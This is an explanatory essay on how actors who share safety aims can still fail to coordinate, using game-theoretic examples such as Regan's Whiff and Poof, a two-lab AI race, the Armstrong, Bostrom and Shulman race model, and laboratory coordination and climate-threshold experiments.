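# How actors who share safety aims defeat each other through different strategies

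## Why sharing a goal is not enough

Actors who want the same outcome can still defeat one another when they pursue it by different strategies. This can happen when several parties try to prevent the same disaster and nobody directs them all, as with states that have nuclear weapons, scientists who study dangerous viruses, and the companies, governments and campaigners trying to avoid a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). A company may conclude that it has to build the most powerful AI systems before a careless rival does, while a campaign group may conclude that the race to build them is the danger. Both cite the same fear, but each one's work makes the other's plan harder to carry out.

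An actor is any person, company, campaign group or state whose choices can affect the outcome. Actors have shared values if they rank the final outcomes the same way, regardless of who brings those outcomes about. So a company that wants AI to go well, but only under its own name, does not share values with a rival that wants the same for itself. Strategic disagreement is a difference over which action leads to the outcome that all the actors want. A coordination failure is a result that every actor judges worse than another result they could have reached together.

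Actors can dread the same outcome and still be far from sharing values in this sense. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and both would probably have preferred complete surrender, yet they nearly went to nuclear war. Because they were also rivals, the crisis doesn't show whether actors who agreed about every outcome would do better. Such actors can fail too, and the simplest demonstration involves two people and two buttons.

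### Whiff and Poof

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagined a world with two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button he can push or leave alone, and neither can influence what the other does. The figures below give the total value of the resulting world, which is all either of them cares about.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
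| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Whiff and Poof should both push. Suppose neither does. Given that Poof has not pushed, Whiff has made the best choice available to him, because pushing would have cut the total from 6 to 0. The same is true of Poof, yet the total is 4 units lower than if both had pushed. The result is stable because improving it requires both to change their choices at once, and each controls only his own.

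Regan was criticizing act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have had better consequences. Whiff and Poof satisfy the theory if they both push, but also if neither does, so Regan called it "indeterminate."

The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that people who are on the same side, and know it, will choose the actions that lead to the best outcome. Regan agreed that in some sense it is obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push, but he denied that their shared aim makes it obvious. If Poof does not push, Whiff should not push either. Whiff therefore has to predict what Poof will do, and he cannot derive that prediction from his own concern for the total. Pushing is the better choice for Whiff if he thinks the chance that Poof will push is more than 3/8, the point at which 10*p* equals 6(1 − *p*).

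Insisting that two people in the same position should do the same thing does not help either. Regan changed the figures so that the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. The best result now requires them to act differently. Different strategies are therefore not a sign of failure in themselves, since a common aim sometimes requires people to divide the work.

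Two people who can talk can escape the trap fairly easily. Under a blog post on Regan's book, *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010), one commenter pointed out that Whiff need only propose that they both push, since proposing it and then pushing beats anything else he could do. The blogger replied that the formal problem survives, because if both then perversely fail to push, each has still done the best he could given what the other did. The blogger's logic is correct, but the commenter's view is a more plausible forecast of how people behave. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, likewise thought that a person who has to decide without knowing what others will do should usually aim at the best joint outcome, because the others probably will too. Regan's own remedy is for each agent first to identify the others who are willing and able to co-operate, and then to do his part in the best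 plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. The first step is easy for two friends but much harder for twenty organisations that hardly know each other.

### What a common aim rules out

The button case has the structure of an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. When the choice is whether to hold back from something dangerous, each side in an assurance game does best to hold back if it expects the other to do so, and not otherwise. A prisoner's dilemma is worse, because each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both hold back than that neither does. In Parfit's version, the police question two suspects separately. If both keep silent, each gets 2 years in prison. If both confess, each gets 10. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 12. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence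 by two years whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves eight years more than if both had kept silent.

Which remedies can work depends on which of the two games the actors are in. In coordination games, as Torges notes, agreements generally enforce themselves, because a party that breaks one also hurts itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to enforce the agreement, or the parties have to change what they care about. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, endorses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's view that people often speak of a prisoner's dilemma where a stag hunt would fit better.

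Regan proved that actors who share one impartial aim cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they were in one, and that they switched one at a time from joint restraint to the unrestrained choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, that choice is at least as good whatever the others do, so no switch would make the outcome worse. Once all had switched, the outcome would be at least as good as it was under joint restraint, which contradicts the assumption that joint restraint is better.

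Parfit reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If the members of a group jointly produce the best outcome, none of them could have improved it by acting differently, so each has done what their common aim required. A theory that gives everybody the same aims can leave people stuck with a worse outcome, as it does Whiff and Poof, but it cannot direct them away from the best one. A prisoner's dilemma arises only when people have different aims, as when each suspect wants to shorten his own sentence.

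For companies that sincerely want AI to be safe, this result means that the worst they could face is an assurance game, but only if their beliefs agree as well as their aims. The proof adds up gains and losses on a single scale, the actual value of the outcome. Regan considered only theories that *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, Sobel's (2010) review of the book, describes as "fully objective", in which an agent's possibly mistaken beliefs have no bearing on what he ought to do. Real actors have to rely on estimates. Where these differ, a switch that improves the outcome by one actor's estimate can worsen it by another's, so the gains and losses are no longer on a single scale and the proof cannot add them up.

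*The Epistemic Prisoner's Dilemma* (MBlume, 2009), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, describes two doctors who want to save the same village from an epidemic. One is more than 99 per cent sure that the disease is malaria, and the other is just as sure that it is bird flu. In separate rooms, each must choose between 5,000 doses of the drug he thinks will work and 10,000 doses of the drug he thinks useless. The malaria doctor expects the malaria drug to add 5,000 useful doses whatever his colleague chooses. His colleague reasons the same way about the bird flu drug, so the village gets only 5,000 doses that work. It would have got 10,000 if each doctor had chosen the drug he thought useless.

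Zollman (2019), in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist*, found the same structure among people who care only about the truth, and care as much about each other's accuracy as their own. Ann puts the chance that a favourite author will finish his series at 0.1, Bob puts it at 0.75, and arguing changes neither's mind. Suppose each can either keep their belief or move to the midpoint, 0.425. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, penalises a belief by the square of its distance from the truth. Ann would expect some penalty even if both held her view. She expects the pair's total penalty to exceed that by 0.42 if neither moves, 0.21 if both move, 0.11 if only Bob moves and 0.53 if only she does. Bob's figures are the same with the roles reversed. Each therefore prefers to stay put whatever the other does, and both expect the result to be worse than if both had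 compromised.

### Two laboratories

The same thing can happen to two AI labs, A and B, that care only whether AI turns out well, not who builds it. The first lab to build a very powerful system determines the outcome. If one lab goes fast while the other is careful, the fast lab builds it first; otherwise, each is equally likely to be first. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration.

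Lab A puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.95 if it builds first with care, and at 0.70 if it builds first in haste. It thinks less of its rival: 0.75 if B builds first with care, 0.40 if B does so in haste. B's opinions are the mirror image, confident about itself and doubtful about A. From these ratings A can work out what to expect:

- If both labs are careful, either may be first, so the chance of a good outcome is (0.95 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.85.
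- If only A is fast, A builds first, and the chance is 0.70.
- If only B is fast, B builds first, and the chance is 0.40.
- If both are fast, the chance is (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55.

A does better by being careful if its rival B is careful (0.85 to 0.70), and by being fast if B is fast (0.55 to 0.40). This is an assurance game, so A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to be careful. If that probability is *p*, A can expect 0.85*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) from being careful and 0.70*p* + 0.55(1 − *p*) from being fast. Being careful is better when *p* is above one half. If each lab thinks the other is only 40 per cent likely to be careful, both will race, and each will regard the result as far worse than if both had been careful.

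The table compares the first case with two others that differ only in A's opinion of B and B's matching opinion of A. In one, the labs trust each other much less. In the other, each lab rates its counterpart exactly as it rates itself.

| Chance of a good outcome, as A sees it | Some trust (B rated 0.75 careful, 0.40 fast) | Little trust (0.35, 0.30) | Full trust (0.95, 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
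| Only A fast | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Only B fast | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both fast | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

When the labs have little trust in each other, A expects to do better by hurrying whether B is careful (0.70 against 0.65) or fast (0.50 against 0.30), yet both labs would rather both be careful than both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and distrust alone produces it, since the labs want the same things. Regan's proof fails here because one lab's switch can raise the chance by its own estimate and lower it by the other's. Both labs start out careful, at 0.65. A switches to haste, which raises the chance to 0.70 by A's estimate and lowers it to 0.30 by B's. B then switches, which raises the chance from 0.30 to 0.50 by B's estimate and lowers it from 0.70 to 0.50 by A's. Each lab made one change that it thought was an improvement, but both estimates fell from 0.65 to 0.50.

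Full trust removes the reason to go fast. A's haste loses 25 percentage points if B is careful and gains nothing if B is fast.

If the first case stays the same except that A's rating of a careful B falls, the game changes when that rating drops below 0.45. At 0.55, A has to be 75 per cent sure that B is being careful before care is the better choice. Below 0.45, haste is better even if A is certain that B is being careful, so a promise of care from B would not help. A now doubts B's competence as well as its intentions, and only evidence about the quality of B's work could change A's choice.

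Lukyanov and Li (2025), in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, found a similar switch in a different model. Their players face a prisoner's dilemma in which the partner may be an "honest" type who always co-operates, and a player who cheats an honest partner suffers a moral penalty. When trust is low, the ordinary dilemma remains, and players become less willing to co-operate as their partners become more willing. When trust is higher, the game starts to resemble a coordination game, and each side's willingness to co-operate encourages the other's.

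A theorem that Robert Aumann published in 1976 supports the objection that reasonable labs would not go on disagreeing like this, but only if the labs start from the same beliefs. The theorem says that if two people have the same prior beliefs, and each one's opinion is common knowledge (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), then their opinions must be equal. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains that another person's different opinion is information, so a reasonable listener revises his own view in response. *Team Disagreement and Productive Persuasion* (2025) models colleagues who start from different beliefs, know one another's starting beliefs, and openly disagree. The theorem does not rule this out.

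Bad luck can also keep reasonable people from agreeing. A commenter on the two-doctors post worked through a case in which each doctor has strong evidence for his own diagnosis and equally strong, though misleading, evidence that his colleague is incompetent. After hearing the colleague's diagnosis, each is still about 99.5 per cent sure that he is right and that the other is incompetent. The labs are in a similar position. They disagree about each other's competence, so neither has much reason to trust the other's assurances that it is competent.

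### Telling distrust from self-interest

A lab that races out of distrust is hard to tell from one that races for its own glory, and game theory offers a formal reason. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) recounts Roger Myerson's result that any finite game between players with inconsistent beliefs can be rewritten as one between players with consistent beliefs and different utilities, without changing any player's expected utility.

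A lab that distrusts its rival and a lab that prefers to win for itself can have almost the same incentives to race. Suppose that A trusts B completely, but values a good outcome from B at only two fifths of a good outcome from its own work, a preference that race models call enmity. A's figures are then 0.665 if both are careful, 0.70 if only A is fast, 0.28 if only B is fast and 0.49 if both are fast. These are almost the same as the figures for the lab with little trust, and they again make a prisoner's dilemma. The fact that a company is racing is therefore little help in judging the common charge that its talk of safety hides self-interest.

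It is easier to tell whether a lab is racing out of distrust or for credit by how it responds to good evidence that its rival is careful and competent. A distrustful lab would slow down, while one that wanted the credit would carry on. The distrustful lab would also be willing to let a careful rival win, by handing over its safety methods or stepping aside when it fell behind.

Openness is another sign of shared values, and *Slow persuasion* (2019) gives this some theoretical support. It analyses a principal who controls what information reaches another party. When their conflict comes only from differing beliefs and the information is valuable, a sufficiently patient principal discloses everything. An actor that sincerely shares its opponents' values therefore has reason to show them its evidence about the risks, and habitual secrecy about that evidence counts against its sincerity. Secrecy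 about technical methods counts for less, because sharing them might speed up a rival in a race.

An actor's stated values are more credible if its private letters and minutes match its public statements, if it held those values before it stood to gain from them, and if it has lost money or position by acting on them. This evidence is not conclusive, because a company may give up revenue to protect its reputation, and most actors have mixed motives. Sincerity is a matter of degree, and judging it requires several kinds of evidence.

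### Four sources of failure

Actors who share a goal can still fail to achieve it because they choose separately, because their beliefs differ, because one of them can act alone, or because nobody can check whether the others keep their promises. These causes often occur together, but they need different solutions.

Whiff and Poof's only problem was that they chose separately, and a conversation would probably have solved it. Different beliefs are harder to deal with, because a conversation may only confirm that they differ. The labs need either evidence that both accept about how safely each of them works, or a compromise that each considers second-best.

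The power to act alone matters because restraint works only if every actor exercises it. In the two-lab example, the fast lab determines the outcome for both. The risk grows with the number of labs. If each of five labs independently has a 0.9 probability of being careful, the probability that all five are careful is only 0.59. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a risky step, the most optimistic of them tends to decide for everyone, a pattern known as the unilateralist's curse.

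Promises are the obvious remedy. Parfit described how they could work even in a prisoner's dilemma. Each party promises restraint on condition that every other party makes the same promise, and the agreement holds if all of them know that all are trustworthy. Without that knowledge, promises may fail even in the milder assurance game. Poof could believe Whiff if he announced that he would push, because a Whiff who meant to leave his button alone would want Poof to do the same and would gain nothing by misleading him. Lab A, however, wants B to be careful whether A itself intends to be careful (0.85 rather than 0.40) or to race (0.70 rather than 0.55). A would therefore promise care in either case, and B learns nothing from the promise unless it can find out for itself what A is doing.

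## Race models and experiments on cooperation

The two-lab example gave each lab only two options, careful or fast, and its numbers were invented. Race models let competitors choose any degree of care, and show how the danger changes with the number of competitors, their hostility and what they know about one another. Experiments test whether people who would all gain from cooperating manage to do so, which the models don't test.

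### A race that recklessness can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

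Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.2, for a score of 0.3. The chance of disaster is then 80 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if the stronger team had won.

A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

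The maximum µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.5, a team can always overtake a fully careful rival by dropping its own precautions. If µ is 5, the capability gap between two teams is usually too large for that.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case has two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. Both choose the same safety level *s*, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things change:

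- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/µ. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing, so it gains *εes*/µ.
- In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is less likely to succeed. This costs it *ε*/2.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = µ/(2*e*). If that figure is above 1, safety is complete. With *n* teams, *n* replaces the 2.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *x* in a two-team race chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to a limit of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risks. If everyone knows every team's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader sets its safety level at that gap divided by *e*, which is just low enough that the runner-up has nothing to gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4.

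The table gives the chance of disaster that these formulas imply when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer in all three information cases. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

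Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage. Nobody has measured µ or enmity for a real race, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing which changes make a race safer, and whether teams would still race if they had no enmity.

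### Racing without enmity

Teams with no enmity share values. As enmity falls towards zero, the risk falls to zero if all capabilities are known, or if none are. But if each of two teams knows only its own capability, and µ is 1, the risk never falls below 33 per cent, however small the enmity.

Each team expects weaker teams to be less careful. As enmity approaches zero, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety level of about 0.6, and one with a capability of 0.3 chooses about 0.3. The stronger team could take more care, but it would then risk losing to a weaker and more reckless team. This is a replaceability argument, the claim that one should do a risky thing because otherwise someone worse will do it. Here the argument is correct for each team, given what the others are doing, but when all the teams act on it, the chance of disaster is one in three.

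When enmity is exactly zero, complete safety by every team is also an equilibrium, because whoever wins is certain to succeed and no team could improve on that. The teams can therefore escape the worse equilibrium, but like Whiff and Poof, they can also get stuck in it.

But this result is fragile because it depends on the highest score always winning. When enmity is very low, the equilibrium scores are very close together. At an enmity of 0.01, a team that raised its safety level by only 0.003 could lose to a rival whose capability was 0.3 lower. Such small differences in safety are unlikely to decide real races. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, presents a model in which luck also affects who wins. In that model, teams with no enmity choose complete safety even if they know only their own capability.

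### Distrust works like enmity

Enmity in the model is a preference about who succeeds. The same mathematics also describes teams that have no such preference but doubt each other's competence. For two teams, A and B, A's expected payoff with enmity *e* is

(A's chance of winning × A's safety) + (1 − *e*) × (B's chance of winning × B's safety).

Now suppose that A would be just as pleased by B's success as by its own, but believes that B's precautions work only a fraction 1 − *d* as well as B thinks. The number *d* measures A's distrust. If B chooses a safety level of 0.8 and *d* is 0.25, A puts B's chance of success at 0.6. A's expected payoff is

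(A's chance of winning × A's safety) + (B's chance of winning × (1 − *d*) × B's safety).

The two expressions are identical except that *d* has replaced *e*, so A makes the same choices in both cases. If B distrusts A to the same degree, and each knows this about the other, the equilibrium is also the same. Two teams that want exactly the same thing, but think each other's precautions are only half as good as claimed, will cut corners as much as two teams with an enmity of 0.5. In the earlier two-lab example, distrust and enmity gave only approximately the same incentives.

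The danger can be even greater when teams distrust each other, because their doubts may be justified. For two teams that know only their own capability, with µ at 1 and *d* at 0.5, the risk is 56 per cent if each is right about its own precautions, as in the table. If each is wrong about itself and right about the other, the winner's AI is half as likely to succeed as the winner believes, and the risk rises to 78 per cent.

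Small amounts of enmity and distrust also compound. A team that values a rival's success at 0.8, and thinks the rival's precautions are 60 per cent as good as claimed, gives that success a weight of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. It therefore races like a team with an enmity of 0.52. An AI company could behave like a bitter rival even if its leaders only mildly prefer to win and only moderately doubt their competitors' precautions.

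Only enmity, not distrust, can explain why a team would sabotage a rival's safety work when it knew the rival was going to win anyway. Distrust reaches its maximum of 1 when a team believes a rival's precautions are worthless. Enmity can rise above 1, which means that a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues mention this case but do not analyse it.

The remedies differ too. Evidence that B is careful reduces A's distrust, but not any wish A has to win for its own sake. A merger addresses both, since A no longer has a rival to distrust or beat.

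The equivalence holds only for doubts about how well a rival's precautions work. A team may also doubt that its rival will be as careful as it promises, but the model excludes this doubt because in equilibrium each team correctly predicts how careful the others will be, given their capabilities.

### What competitors know about each other

The most surprising claim in the 2013 report is that teams become more dangerous as they learn more about one another's capabilities and their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information can do harm.

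In the model, the race is always at least as safe when teams know nothing about capabilities as when they know something. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own. In the table, with enmity at 0.5 or 0.1, the race is safer when all capabilities are known, but the order reverses when capability matters more. With two teams, the formulas make full knowledge more dangerous once µ, which measures how much capability matters, exceeds about 1.7 at an enmity of 0.5, or about 4.1 at an enmity of 0.1. At a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 10 per cent if both capabilities are known and 3 per cent if each team knows only its own.

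A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. A weak team can win only if all the teams are weak, which becomes rare as µ grows. A leader that also knows its rivals' capabilities takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, and close races become rare more slowly as µ grows.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the published version of the 2022 draft, showed that the result also depends on luck. Its model has two states and a number *m*, called decisiveness, that determines how reliably a better score leads to victory. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62 per cent of the time if *m* is 5, and over 99 per cent of the time if *m* is 50. If *m* is infinite, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model.

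In both models, ignorance of one's own capability is at least as safe as private knowledge of it, and full knowledge can be the most dangerous case when enmity is high and the better score nearly always wins. But Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when luck matters more, it is safer for both states to know both capabilities than for each to know only its own. Competitors who know they are far apart in capability have little reason to compete hard. Those who know they are close become more careful, because cutting corners gains them less when luck may decide the race. A weak competitor that doesn't know its rival's capability may keep taking risks.

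In the plotted example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, full knowledge becomes the more dangerous case when *m* passes 6. That figure should not be treated as a general threshold. At the same µ and enmity, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent in both cases, so the example lies close to the dividing line even without luck.

Emery and colleagues argued in their 2022 draft that how much a lead decides an AI race depends on how progress happens. If known algorithms will produce very powerful AI when run on enough computers, a small lead could settle the race, and the race would be safer if teams hid their progress. If researchers still have to search among many possible methods, luck matters more and openness is safer. Two companies with the same aim could therefore disagree about whether to publish their progress, and each sincerely consider the other's policy dangerous, simply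 because they expect AI to advance in different ways.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their theory with four historical cases. One is the race to build intercontinental ballistic missiles in the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

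The other cases are the space race, South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme and the many countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The four chosen cases show how the theory might apply, but they cannot test it. The missile race also does not fit the model well. The model assumes that a state that cannot see its rival's capability still knows how likely each level is. The Americans badly misjudged those probabilities, partly because the Soviets bluffed.

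Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. This matters for AI because a company that comes second may still release a dangerous system. The race becomes more dangerous because each side relies partly on the other's precautions and invests less in its own. When no capabilities are known and enmity is 0.9, giving both sides' precautions equal weight cuts the chosen safety level by 45 per cent, unless that level was already at its maximum. With no enmity there is no reduction, because each side cares about the whole benefit of its precautions.

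*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that hostility matters most when it is extreme. If rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival is not very capable, the trailing rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

All of this concerns information about capabilities. Information about precautions may have a different effect, because a competitor that sees a rival being careful can be careful too. Neither the 2013 model nor its successor allows for this, since each competitor chooses once and cannot make agreements. Emery and colleagues pointed out that when competitors can make agreements, information can make everyone better off, because each side can base its behaviour on the other's. Their warning about openness therefore doesn't count against inspecting a rival's safety work, unless the inspections would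 also reveal how close the rival is to winning.

### When the least effort decides

The race models assume that competitors reach an equilibrium, but when there is more than one, the models do not explain how people arrive at the good one. Economists have studied this with laboratory games in which everyone does best if everyone makes an effort.

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studied groups whose earnings depended on the lowest effort of any member. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. In each round, between 14 and 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times his or her own effort. After each round,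 the students learned the lowest effort and played again.

The payoffs made this an assurance game. Each student earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else had chosen 1 earned only $0.10.

In the first round the students' choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72 per cent were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and 84 per cent immediately chose the highest effort, rising to 96 per cent by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, choices fell even faster, with 84 per cent at the lowest effort within five rounds. The students had just seen almost everyone choose the highest effort, but this did not persuade them that the others would keep choosing it once it cost money.

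Large groups struggle because each member needs to be more confident in every other member. Suppose the only choices are 7 and 1. A student should choose 7 if the chance that everyone else will do so is at least one half. That means being 50 per cent sure of the other person in a pair, but about 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14 in a group of 15, assuming they decide independently.

The students were playing for their own money, however, and people with shared values would find the game easier. Someone who cared about the total earnings of a group of 15 would lose $0.60 by choosing 7 in vain, but would gain $17.40 by choosing 7 when everyone else did. That person should choose 7 if there is at least a 1-in-30 chance that all the others will, which requires about 78 per cent confidence in each of them. So the experiment exaggerates the difficulty for organisations that share a goal,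 but shared values would not be enough for a group whose members were only 70 per cent sure of one another.

Groups are less vulnerable if their success does not depend on the worst member. In a companion experiment that Crawford also describes, groups of nine students earned more when the group's median effort was high and their own effort was close to it, so a single low choice could not ruin everyone's earnings. Effort did not collapse, and in almost every session it settled at the first round's median. By analogy, a safety standard that most companies followed might survive a few defectors but be hard to raise later.

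The type of danger determines which of these games resembles AI development. If a single reckless company could cause a catastrophe for everyone, the outcome depends on the restraint of the least careful company. For harms that grow gradually with the number of careless companies, the average or median level of restraint matters more.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The students in the effort game knew exactly what each choice would bring, but people trying to avoid a catastrophe often do not know how much restraint is enough. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports experiments on groups trying to stay on the safe side of a dangerous threshold. They found that fear of crossing a known threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which co-operation is almost assured, even when the groups are uncertain how bad the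 catastrophe would be. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies brings the prisoner's dilemma back.

Barrett and Dannenberg asked how much uncertainty a group can tolerate in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each group had ten players, and each player had €31 and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every player received €0.05 for each chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

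The experimenters ran five versions with ten groups each. The threshold was either exactly 150 chips or a number drawn at random from a known range centred on 150.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 150 | 80% |
| 145–155 | 40% |
| 140–160 | 0% |
| 135–165 | 0% |
| 100–200 | 0% |

The payoffs explain most of this pattern. If players know the threshold is 150, each can buy ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for €6 and avoid losing €15. A player who expects the others to do their part does best by doing the same.

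If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 per cent. This reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who buys the chip, on top of the €0.05 that every chip pays. At that return, only the cheap chips are worth buying, so the group tends to stop at 100 chips, where catastrophe is almost certain.

For the narrowest range, 145 to 155, an extra chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by about 10 per cent and is worth roughly €1.55, so even an expensive chip pays for itself. By the same calculation, an extra chip is worth only about €0.80 when the range is 140 to 160. Expensive chips stop paying for themselves when the range is about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg call this width a "dividing line", and the players' behaviour changed sharply around it.

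This prisoner's dilemma exists only because the players cared about their own money. In the widest range, an extra chip is worth €0.20 to the buyer but €2 to the group, which is twice the price of an expensive chip. Players who counted everyone's losses as their own would keep buying, as expected from Regan's proof when they share the same beliefs.

The comparison with AI is weakest here because the players all had the same information about the range, whereas AI developers disagree about how capable a system must become before it is dangerous. In the same game, an impartial player who is convinced that the threshold is no higher than 100 would refuse to pay €1 for another chip once the group has bought 100, believing it would bring the group only €0.50. A player who differs only in thinking the threshold could be 200 will see this refusal as selfish.

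Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether better information can help a group recover from a bad start. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia and divided them into groups of six. Each person received $40, and in each of ten rounds could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account. If the account was below a set threshold at the end, everyone lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. With a threshold of $120, a group could reach it if each person gave $20, leaving each with $20. If nobody gave anything, each would be left with $4.

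Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, 20 of those 30 groups unexpectedly received an early warning that narrowed the range, to $84–156 for ten of them and to $108–132 for the other ten.

Groups that remained uncertain throughout co-operated poorly. The wider warning did not help. The narrower one increased co-operation and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably. When a warning comes halfway through, group members already mistrust each other and have paid in too little, and they have less time to make up the shortfall. Scientists who hope that clearer evidence of danger will eventually bring AI companies together should therefore want that evidence early, and it would have to be precise.

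### Trust over time

A common objection to such experiments is that the players are strangers who meet for an hour or two. Organisations deal with one another for years and can learn who keeps promises.

Van Huyck and colleagues found some support for this objection when they put students into pairs with the same payoffs as before. In fixed pairs, 90 per cent of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but when partners changed every round, there was no clear trend. A student with a permanent partner could choose 7 while the partner chose 1, lose $0.60 once, and earn it back in the first round after the partner also chose 7.

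But keeping the same members from round to round was not enough for the large groups. One student's higher effort could not raise the group's lowest effort unless all the others followed. In a few sessions the experimenters announced everybody's choice instead of only the lowest, and Crawford concludes that this made little difference. Two companies may therefore be able to build trust by taking turns to show restraint, while a dozen are likely to need some way of showing restraint at the same time.

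Talking can help a group cooperate. The students in the effort game could not talk to one another, so the game is a poor guide to how companies behave when their leaders can. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three poor players in each group of six pay as much as possible for three rounds, while three rich players paid nothing. Once they were free to choose, the rich players still paid much less. In other groups, the players could announce how much they intended to give, and many more of those groups avoided the catastrophe. The rich players used their pledges to promise compensation, and the poor players believed them.

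Everyone in that experiment knew the threshold. In other experiments with a known threshold, the amounts that players proposed, pledged and paid matched closely. When the threshold was uncertain, players pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged. Years of experience could widen these gaps, because each side would collect evidence that the other's promises were unreliable.

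Role-playing exercises come closer to the setting of an AI race. In Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and AI companies, and can negotiate as the technology advances. Players can make moves that a simple model leaves out, but facilitators help decide what each move achieves. If most games end in a race, that may reflect the rules and the facilitators' expectations as well as the players' choices.

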